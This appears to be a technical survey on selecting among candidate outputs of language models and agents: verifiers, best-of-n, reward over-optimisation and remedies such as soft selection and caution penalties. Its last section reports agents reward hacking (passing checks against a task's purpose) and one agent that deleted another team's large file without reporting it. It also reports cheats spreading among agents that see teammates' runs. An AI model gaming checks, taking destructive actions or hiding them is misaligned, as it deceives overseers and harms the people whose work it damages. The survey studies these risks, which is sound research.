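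Plans are hard to judge because they have no results to inspect. A judge can check whether a plan is complete and consistent, but a well-written plan may still depend on a false assumption. Recent studies have mostly tested selection among actions or finished attempts, where a benchmark can grade the outcome, so there is little evidence on how well judges recognise good plans before they are carried out.

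The engineer can still look for evidence on the points where the candidates disagree. The live-copy plans assume that all customers can accept a pause at the same time, and the double-writing plans assume that the team can safely change the application. A few phone calls and a small trial on a copy of the database would probably settle more than another round of scoring.

### Choosing each action

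An agent can also draw several possible next actions, score them and carry out the best one. This can catch a mistake before it affects later steps, but comparing actions at every step takes a lot of computation. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score the agent's first proposal. The agent draws alternatives only if the score is low, and the same model then ranks them.

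The test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, with MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent. Costs are given as multiples of the cost of one ordinary attempt.

| Method | Issues solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Three actions compared at every step, agent's own model as judge | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Three actions compared at every step, untrained small model as judge | 76.4% | 2.26 |
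| Actions compared at 3.4% of steps, trained small model as judge | 77.2% | 1.09 |
| Three finished attempts, agent's own model as judge | 75.9% | 3.50 |
| Three finished attempts, perfect choice | 82.2% | 3.00 |

The cost saving is more convincing than the gain in success, which was about nine issues out of 500. Repeated runs without selection varied by about 1.4 points. The researchers had also tuned the threshold for "low" scores on 202 of the same issues, and they counted the small model as free. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent and no separate tuning, selective checking raised success from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost. Choosing among three finished attempts did equally well but cost 4.19 times as much as one attempt. A perfect choice among the three would have reached 80.6%.

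Selection at each step could do better than that perfect choice, because it can lead to an attempt that isn't among the three. Even so, the perfect choice shows that better selection among finished attempts could gain much more than either method did.

### Choosing among finished attempts

A selector has the most to examine when attempts are finished, including error messages, test results and the final product. Kwok and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each Terminal-Bench task. A random attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time and the chosen one 86.5%, while a perfect choice would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, they drew one attempt from each of three models. The success rate was 76.1% with random choice and 78.2% with selection, and would have been 84.4% with perfect choice. The best of the three models, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 76.8% of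 the tasks, so selecting among all three added only 1.4 points over always using that model.

Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, to judge each step of a run. To choose among attempts, Scout scores each one by the probability that it is correct. They tested it on attempts that Kwok and colleagues had collected, 445 at 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and 1,498 at the 500 SWE-bench issues. They compared it with other verifiers choosing from the same pools and with Claude Opus 4.6 making a single attempt.

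| Method | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Scout selects | 90.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro selects | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash selects | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, single attempt | 81.8% | 75.6% |

Scout's lead over much larger judges shows that training on labelled failures can matter more than size. But the reported rise from 81.8% to 90.2% doesn't measure what selection added, because it compares Scout's choices with a separate agent's success rate, not with a random choice from the same pool. Kwok and colleagues' ceiling of 92.1% can't safely replace that missing comparison, because the two papers use different baselines. Scout's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is also only about five of the 89 tasks. Most of Scout's training runs came from terminal work. In biology, which its training did not include, selection among 16 attempts raised success from 50.1%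 to 53.2%.

VeriHarness has the most complete comparison of selectors. Zhang and colleagues drew ten attempts per task on five benchmarks of office work, spreadsheets and code, and had every selector choose from the same ten. The table shows average scores when the same model generates and judges the attempts.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
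| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Judge scores each attempt | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Pairwise tournament | 49.1 | 51.3 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 49.5 | 51.2 |
| Judge with files and tools | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, selection only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness with revision | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Perfect choice | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Selection gained 4.4 and 4.1 points over a single attempt, and revision raised the total gains to 6.2 and 6.4. Only about half of the gain from selection came from access to files and tools, so the instructions about what to check also mattered. The gains depended on variety among the attempts. On APEX-Agents, selection with Claude Opus 4.8 beat the average attempt by 6.1 points when the attempts disagreed and by 0.6 when they all gave the same answer.

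The researchers spent over $100,000 generating about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each, so ten attempts cost about $40 per task before any checking. A six-point gain may not be worth that much for a report that someone will read once, but $40 would be a small expense for a database migration.

### A check to run first

Before relying on a selector, compare it with random choice and perfect choice on the same pool:

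1. Collect tasks like the real ones, with outcomes that someone can grade. Draw as many candidates per task as you plan to use.
2. Grade every candidate without looking at the selector's scores.
3. Calculate the average grade of all the candidates (random choice), of the selected ones, and of the best one for each task (perfect choice).
4. Calculate the share of the possible gain that the selector achieved:

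$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{selected}-\text{random}}{\text{perfect}-\text{random}}$$

In the single-step comparison of three finished attempts with MiniMax-M2.7, the single-attempt rate stands in for the result of choosing at random.

| Pool and selector | Random | Selected | Perfect | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, science and general knowledge, 100 answers, Weaver | 68.4 | 87.7 | 91.9 | 82% |
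| AIME 2025, 8 answers, trained selector | 37.9 | 54.2 | 60.0 | 74% |
| MATH, 256 answers, majority vote | 27 | 45 | 88 | 30% |
| Terminal-Bench, 5 attempts, LLM-as-a-Verifier | 83.1 | 86.5 | 92.1 | 38% |
| Office work and code, 10 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, VeriHarness | 49.6 | 53.7 | 63.1 | 30% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 3 attempts by MiniMax-M2.7, LLM-as-a-Verifier | 75.5 | 75.9 | 82.2 | 6% |

The best selectors recovered most of the possible gain on questions with short answers, but less than half of it on agents' attempts. These two shares aren't strictly comparable, because a larger pool allows a larger gain. If the grades are noisy, perfect selection also looks better than it is, since the highest of ten grades will often include some luck.

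If perfect choice is hardly better than random choice, a better selector can't help much, and the effort should go into getting better or more varied candidates. If perfect choice is much better than random choice but the selector isn't, drawing more candidates will mostly add computation. A selector that does worse than random choice should not be used. Measuring a gain of three or four points reliably takes several hundred tasks, but far fewer are enough to show that a selector doesn't work.

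The engineer has only one migration and no known correct answer. Two experienced colleagues could grade the 20 plans without seeing the selector's scores or each other's grades. If they broadly agree with each other but not with the selector, the engineer should use their grades to choose.

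## When a flawed score picks the wrong candidate

A selector that beats random choice when picking from ten candidates can do worse than random choice when picking from a thousand. It ranks candidates by a proxy score, a measurable substitute for the true quality the user wants. Drawing more candidates raises the winner's average proxy score, but past some point it can lower the winner's true quality, which is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

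### How far selection moves the output

The strength of best-of-n selection can be calculated without knowing whether the score is any good. To get the win rate, add one fresh draw from the reference model to the n candidates. If there are no ties, each of the n + 1 outputs is equally likely to have the highest score. The fresh draw comes top with probability 1/(n + 1), so the selected candidate beats it with probability

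$$\text{win rate}=\frac{n}{n+1}$$

This win rate is calculated with the same score that was used to select the candidate. A program that assigned scores at random would have the same win rate by its own scores, so a high win rate is not evidence of quality.

The KL divergence, which preference tuning uses as a penalty, can also measure how far selection moves the distribution of outputs away from the reference model. It is the average, over selected outputs, of the natural logarithm of an output's probability after selection divided by its probability in the reference model.

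To calculate it for best-of-n, give each output a rank u, the share of the reference model's outputs that score lower. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n lands below u only if all n draws do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density at u is $nu^{n-1}$. A single draw has density 1, so $nu^{n-1}$ is also the ratio to average. Since $\log u$ averages −1/n for the best of n draws,

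$$\text{KL}=\log n+(n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right)=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is exact when outputs never tie. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) credits Beirami and colleagues with proving that it is an upper bound for a finite set of outputs, and Mroueh with relaxing the assumptions. The true divergence can be much lower, and is zero at any n if the model always gives the same answer.

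| n | Win rate under the selecting score | Bound on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |

At n = 64, a rare output that the selector greatly overrates can become almost 64 times as likely, because the probability ratio at the very top of the ranking is close to n. The divergence understates this effect because it is an average, and each fourfold increase in n adds only 1.2 to 1.4 to it.

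### A noisy scorer

Suppose true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. A candidate that scores 2 has an expected true quality of 1.

The highest-scoring of ten candidates has an average score of 2.18 but an average true quality of 1.09, so half of the apparent gain from selection is not real. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and pays too much.

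The winner's curse alone doesn't make more draws harmful. Gao and colleagues prove that, for independent normal quality and error with mean zero,

$$\text{expected true quality}=\text{score}\times\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality}+\text{variance of error}}$$

The fraction is always positive, so a higher score means higher expected quality. A noisier scorer shrinks the gains but doesn't reverse them.

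### A scorer that a few candidates can fool

Now suppose the scorer is perfect for 99% of candidates, whose true quality again follows the standard normal distribution. The other 1% have a true quality of −3, but the scorer ranks them above everything else. In the migration example, these could be plans that are described as having no downtime but rely on a feature the old database lacks, and the scorer could rank them first because it is based mainly on downtime.

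If any such plan is in the batch, it wins. With $m_n$ as the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, the expected true quality is

$$0.99^n\,m_n-3\,(1-0.99^n)$$

Raising n from 10 to 100 increases the chance that the batch contains a fooling plan from 10% to 63% and lowers the expected quality from about 1.1 to about −1.0.

| n | Noisy scorer: average winning score | Noisy scorer: true quality | Fooled scorer: true quality |
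|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | −0.98 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −3.00 |

The two scorers are about equally useful at n = 10, so a test at that size would not reveal which one is dangerous. The usual accuracy test, which measures how often a scorer picks the better of two random candidates, would wrongly favor the fooled scorer, with 98% accuracy against 75% for the noisy one. This is why a selector's errors on the candidates it picks matter more than its average accuracy, as Liu and colleagues argued.

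The theory of heavy-tailed error generalises this. A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Large normal errors are so rare that a very high score usually requires some real quality as well as a lucky error. When errors have heavier tails than quality does, a very high score most likely comes from a huge error on an otherwise ordinary candidate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), cited by Khalaf and colleagues, shows that a penalty on KL divergence doesn't solve the problem in reinforcement learning when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. If those errors are unrelated to quality, selection stops helping. In the example above it does harm, because the candidates that the scorer overrates are also bad.

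### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring over-optimisation directly would require people to judge a very large number of outputs. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, and treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they selected answers by proxy score and checked the gold scores of the selected answers.

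The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the best-of-n results fitted

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where R is the gain in gold score over a single draw. The coefficient α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly errors eat into it. The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance.

Doubling the distance quadruples the divergence, which takes far more candidates. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at a divergence of 4, or about 150 candidates, and would disappear entirely only at about 24 million. Under this law, drawing two or three times as many candidates as the peak requires loses little of the gain. The gain can fall much faster when errors are concentrated in a few bad candidates, as with the fooled scorer.

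Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it predicted the gold scores well. This was a real prediction, though for one family of models. Their other findings were:

- Larger proxy models gave higher peaks, with α and β changing smoothly with size.
- More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Going over the same data four times gave no improvement.
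- A larger model writing the answers gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.
- Reinforcement learning against the same proxies needed much more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods.

They attribute part of the gap between proxy and gold scores to ordinary noise, and the eventual fall in the gold score mainly to candidates unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. This explanation is plausible, but the fitted curve doesn't test it.

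The experiment is four years old and used models from the GPT-3 series. Its gold reward was itself a reward model, so the experiment did not measure any difference between that model's scores and what people want. Over-optimisation could start earlier with real users.

### How much preference data is enough?

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theory, answers have independent, normally distributed qualities with standard deviation σ, and a selector learns about them only from M pairwise comparisons. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, and selection may not exceed a divergence of K, then no method can gain more than

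$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Beyond some divergence, the comparisons contain too little information to justify selecting any harder. This data limit grows with the square root of a logarithm, so doubling it when pM is large would require raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion.

The theory also suggests strengthening selection until K is about log(pM). For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so the best n should grow roughly in proportion to pM, the number of relevant comparisons. A team that doubles its preference data could try doubling n, although the gain in quality would be small.

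To test the law, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and they selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and plain log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell which is the better fit. Both fitted far better than M (57%) or its square root (80%). With noise-free labels, the square root of log M fitted better than plain log M for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

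The close fit is somewhat surprising, because the theory assumes that a selector learns nothing about answers that never appeared in a comparison, whereas real reward models generalise from one answer to another. For this reason, the formula is more useful as a guide to diminishing returns than for calculating a safe n.

### Is best-of-n optimal?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n can fall short of the best possible method even with the ideal n, while Sriraman and Block prove that it is optimal with a well-chosen n. These theoretical results are compatible because the two papers measure different things.

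Huang and colleagues aim to maximize average true reward. They assume the reward model's average squared error, $\varepsilon^2$, is small on the reference model's typical outputs. They also measure *coverage*, C, the average ratio of an output's probability under a better model to its probability under the reference model. Coverage in this sense is different from pass@k. If the better model always proposes the customer-by-customer migration, which makes up 2% of the reference model's plans, C is 50.

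They prove that no method can guarantee a loss much below $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ relative to the better model. For best-of-n, leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the loss is

$$\frac{C}{n}+\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$$

A larger n shrinks the first term because the batch is more likely to contain a good candidate. It raises the second because selection can make any output up to n times as likely, so the squared error among selected outputs can be up to n times the ordinary level. The best choice of n leaves a loss of about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. If C is close to 1 and ε is 0.001, that is about 0.01, ten times the theoretical minimum. Huang and colleagues construct problems in which best-of-n has a loss this large.

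Sriraman and Block use win rate and ranking errors instead, for two reasons. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons, so there may be no meaningful "true" score for the model to match. And doubling every score would change the squared error without changing which candidate wins.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Average true reward | Win rate |
| Reward model's error | Average squared difference from the true reward | Share of pairs ranked wrongly |
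| Best-of-n with the ideal n | Can fall well short of the optimum | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n with a very large n | Over-optimises | Over-optimises |

At n = 100, the fooled scorer's choice beats a fresh draw 37% of the time, down from 82% at n = 10. If the fooling plans were worth −300 instead of −3, average quality would drop from about −1 to −189, but the win rate would still be 37% because every loss counts the same, however bad the plan is. Huang and colleagues' constructions rely on rare outputs with large reward errors, so they hardly affect Sriraman and Block's result.

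When every answer is either right or wrong, win rate and average quality amount to the same goal, and well-tuned best-of-n does well on both. Win rate is also a sensible goal for a chatbot whose users compare similar answers. For a database migration, average quality is the better goal, because a plan that loses customer records is far worse than one that takes an hour longer. Sriraman and Block prove that a low rate of ranking errors gives no guarantee about average reward.

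Both optimality results require a suitable n, and the ideal value depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance.

### Tuning n on true labels

The simplest remedy is to find the peak by experiment, using prompts for which someone can supply true grades:

1. Draw a large batch of N candidates for each prompt, and record each one's proxy score and true grade.
2. Calculate the average true grade of the winner for every n up to N.
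3. Choose the n with the highest average, and check it on other prompts.

Step 2 doesn't require new batches. Sort the N candidates from lowest to highest score, and let $q_i$ be the true grade of the one in position i. This candidate wins a group of n only if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 candidates below it, so the average over all possible groups is

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,q_i$$

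Suppose four candidates, ordered from lowest score to highest, have true grades of 2, 5, 8 and 4. If we draw n of them at random and keep the one with the highest score, the expected grade is 4.75 for one draw, 5.5 for two, 5.0 for three and 4.0 for four, so the best n for this prompt is two. Averaging over many prompts makes these estimates reliable enough to use.

Khalaf and colleagues automate the search with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It converts the proxy scores to ranks u, estimates the true grade $r(u)$ at each rank, and solves for the n at which another draw would neither help nor hurt:

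$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

The factor $1+n\log u$ is positive only for ranks above $e^{-1/n}$, which is the 90th percentile for n = 10 and the 99th for n = 100. Raising n shifts probability from candidates below that rank to those above it, so the labeled set has to include enough top-scoring candidates to show whether they are really better. A hundred candidates labeled at random would include only about one from the top 1%.

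HedgeTune relies on the curve having a single turning point. The first version of the paper includes a proof that this holds for any bounded true reward, but the claim is too general. Suppose a candidate is good only if its score falls between the 50th and 80th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th. The chance of selecting a good one is 41% with two draws, 17% with 20, 70% with 250 and 37% with 1,000. This pattern is probably unusual, but plotting the whole curve would reveal it and takes almost no effort.

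The n that works best on average can also be wrong for individual prompts. One prompt may have no candidates that fool the scorer, while another has many, so that n may be too small for the first and too large for the second.

### Softening the choice

*Soft best-of-n* replaces the strict maximum with a weighted lottery. The program draws and scores n candidates as usual, then returns candidate i with probability

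$$\frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

where s is the score. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely to win, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. With scores of 1, 2 and 3 and λ = 1, the candidates win 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. A candidate that fools the scorer then has only a good chance of winning instead of a certainty.

The lottery also limits how far selection can move the output. For scores between 0 and 1, Aminian and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most

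$$\log\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-\lambda}}$$

For n = 64 and λ = 2 this is 1.9, compared with 3.2 for ordinary best-of-64. They report that softening reduces over-optimisation, especially when the reward model is poor.

Much of this benefit probably comes from selecting less strongly. Suppose the scores are ranks between 0 and 1, n is large and λ is 10. A candidate at the 90th percentile is then 37% as likely to be chosen as one at the top, compared with 35% in ordinary best-of-11, so the two methods make similar choices. Softening can therefore correct for a batch that is too large, but a team that already knows the best n may gain little from it.

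The tests by Khalaf and colleagues are consistent with this. They took 60,000 answers to one prompt and reversed the relationship between score and quality among the top scorers. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft selection with the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. With trained reward models as proxies, the true reward from ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while tuned soft selection could stay near the peak. When a proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the score.

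They also propose *best-of-Poisson*, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, samples that many candidates, and returns the one with the highest score. It comes very close to the highest average score possible for a given KL divergence and has only one setting to tune. But that score is still the proxy, so best-of-Poisson also over-optimises when the average number of candidates is too high.

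### Capping the effect of selection

Ordinary best-of-n uses one number both to search for good candidates and to limit how strongly it selects. Huang and colleagues separate these jobs in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism:

1. Draw and score N candidates.
2. Find a cut-off λ such that the average of $\max(0,\,s_i-\lambda)$ over the batch equals a chosen constant β.
3. Go through the candidates in random order, accepting each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off.
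4. Return the first one accepted.

With scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and β = 0.2, the cut-off is 0.33. The lowest candidate is never chosen, and the others are chosen about 8%, 33% and 58% of the time. A larger β lowers the cut-off and makes the choice more cautious. For a fixed β, the method can raise any output's probability only by a limited amount, even if N is unlimited. Huang and colleagues prove that the method achieves the best possible guarantee on average reward.

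In experiments with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and 8,192 candidates per question, the pessimistic method had a large advantage over best-of-n only when the reward model was weak. On the GSM8K maths problems, best-of-n with the smallest reward model made accuracy 5.6% worse than a single draw, while the pessimistic method made it 0.9% better. With the two largest reward models, both methods improved accuracy by 12–13%, and best-of-n was slightly ahead. Many of the differences on other tasks were within the margin of error. The comparison used the best β for the pessimistic method but a fixed n for best-of-n, so it doesn't show that the pessimistic method beats well-tuned best-of-n.

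Sriraman and Block propose an even simpler cap. Their method draws N candidates and returns one at random from the top 1/M by score. No output can become more than about M times as likely as it is under the model, and in theory performance doesn't fall as N grows. They prove that the method matches the best possible win rate up to constant factors when M is well chosen, but they report no experiments.

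The cap helps with one of the two invented scorers and hurts with the other. Suppose N is very large and M is 10. With the fooled scorer, a tenth of the shortlist consists of fooling candidates, and the expected true quality is 1.3. Ordinary best-of-n never gets above 1.1 with this scorer, and it drops to −3 when n is large. With the noisy scorer, the same cap limits true quality to 1.2, while ordinary best-of-100 reaches 1.8. The cap protects against rare, serious errors in the score, but it discards some of the score's information when there are no such errors.

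If a person makes the final choice, showing them the whole shortlist is more useful than picking one plan from it at random. Out of 100 migration plans, the top ten would contain about one with a wrongly high score. An engineer who noticed the missing database feature could discard that plan and still have nine strong ones.

### Penalising unfamiliar candidates

If the worst errors occur on unfamiliar outputs, a selector could lower the scores of those outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes an earlier method by Jinnai and colleagues that favours candidates close to the reference model's distribution in an embedding space. The method compares every pair of candidates, so its computation grows with the square of their number, and 512 candidates require about 131,000 comparisons.

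Yu and colleagues propose a cheaper penalty called *caution*:

1. Take an internal layer of the reward model as a fixed target.
2. Train a small network to predict that layer's values on typical answers from the reference model. This needs prompts but no labels.
3. For each new candidate, measure the network's prediction error. The error should be small for familiar kinds of answer and large for unfamiliar ones.
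4. Put the scores and errors on a common scale, subtract a multiple of the error from the score, and return the candidate with the highest result.

They tested caution on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scored by the open reward model OASST, and trained the predictor only on GSM8K. The table shows accuracy at the best n for each method and at n = 512. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, mostly outside mathematics.

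| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best n | BIG-Bench Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution improved on the reward model even at the n where the reward model did best, which is stronger evidence than a comparison at n = 512 alone. Caution reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, since accuracy still fell 1.5 points from its peak.

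On the two harder sets, using the penalty alone to pick the most familiar-looking answer was right more often than combining it with the reward model's score. Yu and colleagues conclude that the reward model was misleading on these tasks. Part of the penalty's benefit may also come from formatting. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a wordy wrong answer first out of 1,000 even though it lacked the required final line, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. A rule that rejected badly formatted answers might have achieved some of the same gain.

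How well the penalty works depends on what the small network predicts and how large it is. When it predicted the output of a random network instead of the reward model's internal values, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 75%. Larger predictors matched the reward model's values more closely but selected slightly worse answers, possibly because they also predicted unfamiliar answers well.

Familiarity is a reasonable sign of quality when problems have one right answer and a standard way of writing it, but it could work badly for choosing between strategies. Only 1% of the migration plans move records on first use, so a penalty for unfamiliar text might cause a familiar live-copy plan to be chosen over a sound plan of that kind. The engineer can reduce this risk by applying the penalty only when comparing plans that use the same strategy. The best few from each strategy can then go to someone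 who can check the facts they depend on.

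## Effects on safety

A system that draws several candidate plans can discard a dangerous one and still have another to return. It can also compare plans before anyone acts on them, or return nothing if every candidate is bad. But drawing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one has a rare fault, and a flawed selector may pick that one.

### How extra candidates can help

Sampling more candidates makes a strict filter practical. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are unsafe, and a filter passes 1% of the unsafe answers and half of the safe ones. About one in a thousand answers that pass would then be unsafe. A system that drew only one answer per request would have nothing to return more than half the time, so its developers would probably loosen the filter. With ten draws, the system would have nothing to return on only about 0.2% of requests.

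Comparing plans can also reveal a risk that isn't stated in any single plan. An engineer who has read only live-copy plans may not realize that the pause for all customers is optional until they see a double-writing plan.

Some direct evidence suggests that best-of-n can reduce harm. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) sampled 256 answers to each of 714 prompts from benchmarks of harmful requests. They removed answers that a safety model, Llama Guard 3, rated unsafe, and ranked the rest with the reward model Skywork. A separate classifier judged 9.1% of the returned answers harmful when the system drew one candidate and 6.8% when it drew 256. These percentages leave out requests that got no answer, which are more common with a single draw, so the fall in harmful answers per request was probably smaller. The result also depended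 on the reward model, since ranking the same candidates with a different one led to more dangerous answers.

### Rare faults in large batches

The formula for the chance of at least one correct candidate also gives the chance of at least one faulty candidate. A fault that occurs in 0.1% of candidates has a 1.6% chance of appearing at least once in a batch of 16 and a 63% chance in a batch of 1,000.

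Most safety tests draw only one or a few answers per request, so they miss faults this rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. They took one answer to each request by greedy decoding, then sampled 10,000 more at temperature 1. A judge model marked the harmful answers. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

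| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request counts in the last column even if only one answer in 10,000 was harmful, so these models still refused most of the time. The columns differ in sampling method as well as number of answers. Judging errors also matter more at this scale, since a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would put 63% of requests in the last column through errors alone. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge made such errors less often on its answers, but they could still account for part of the other models' totals.

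Drawing 10,000 answers per request takes too much computation for routine testing. Angell and colleagues therefore also sampled from a modified model, q, that gives harmful answers more often than the original model, p. They estimated the original rate from k of these answers as

$$\hat{P}(\text{harmful})=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

where $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the judge marks answer $y_i$ as harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the modified model counts as only a thousandth of one. The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 were enough to estimate a rate of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so customers of a commercial service can't use it.

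Ordinary rewording could change the estimated rate for a request by several orders of magnitude, so a test of one prompt is a poor guide to a slightly different one. The estimates were more useful across many prompts. Those for 30% of the reworded requests predicted the highest rate among the rest fairly well.

Best-of-n multiplies the number of rare outputs a service generates. If one answer in a million is harmful, a service with a million requests a day generates about one harmful answer a day when it samples one answer per request, and about 64 with best-of-64. Users see only the selected answers, so a good selector can keep them from seeing any of the harmful ones.

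An agent's discarded run may already have done damage. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. If this had been one of 16 runs on a live system, choosing a different run would not have restored the file, so each run needs its own copy of anything it can change.

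### Cheating runs among the candidates

Agents also cheat, which means passing a task's checks in a way that violates its purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, and Faisal gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. If an agent had the same rate on every task and its runs were independent, batches would contain cheating this often:

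| Agent | Runs with cheating | Chance of at least one in 4 runs | In 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 3% | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 15% | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 28% | 74% |

The rates are uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5's rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the chance of at least one occurrence in 16 runs could be anywhere from 18% to 73%.

Cheating rates also differ between tasks, which makes a batch less likely to contain cheating than if every task had the same average rate. Suppose an agent cheats in 51% of runs on two of the 25 scenarios and never on the other 23. Its average is still 4.1%, but a batch of 16 runs on a randomly chosen scenario contains cheating only 8% of the time, because extra runs on the other 23 never produce any. The 49% is therefore an upper limit for an agent with that average.

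Real cheating rates may be about this uneven. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice reports a tentative test on another benchmark, where Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most environments but often cheated in two. In 16 attempts at a task like those two, the model would probably cheat at least once.

Runs are independent only if the agents can't see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Sharing work doesn't make the first cheat more likely, but it can spread that cheat through most of a batch. Developers should hide both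 accepted and rejected runs from other agents.

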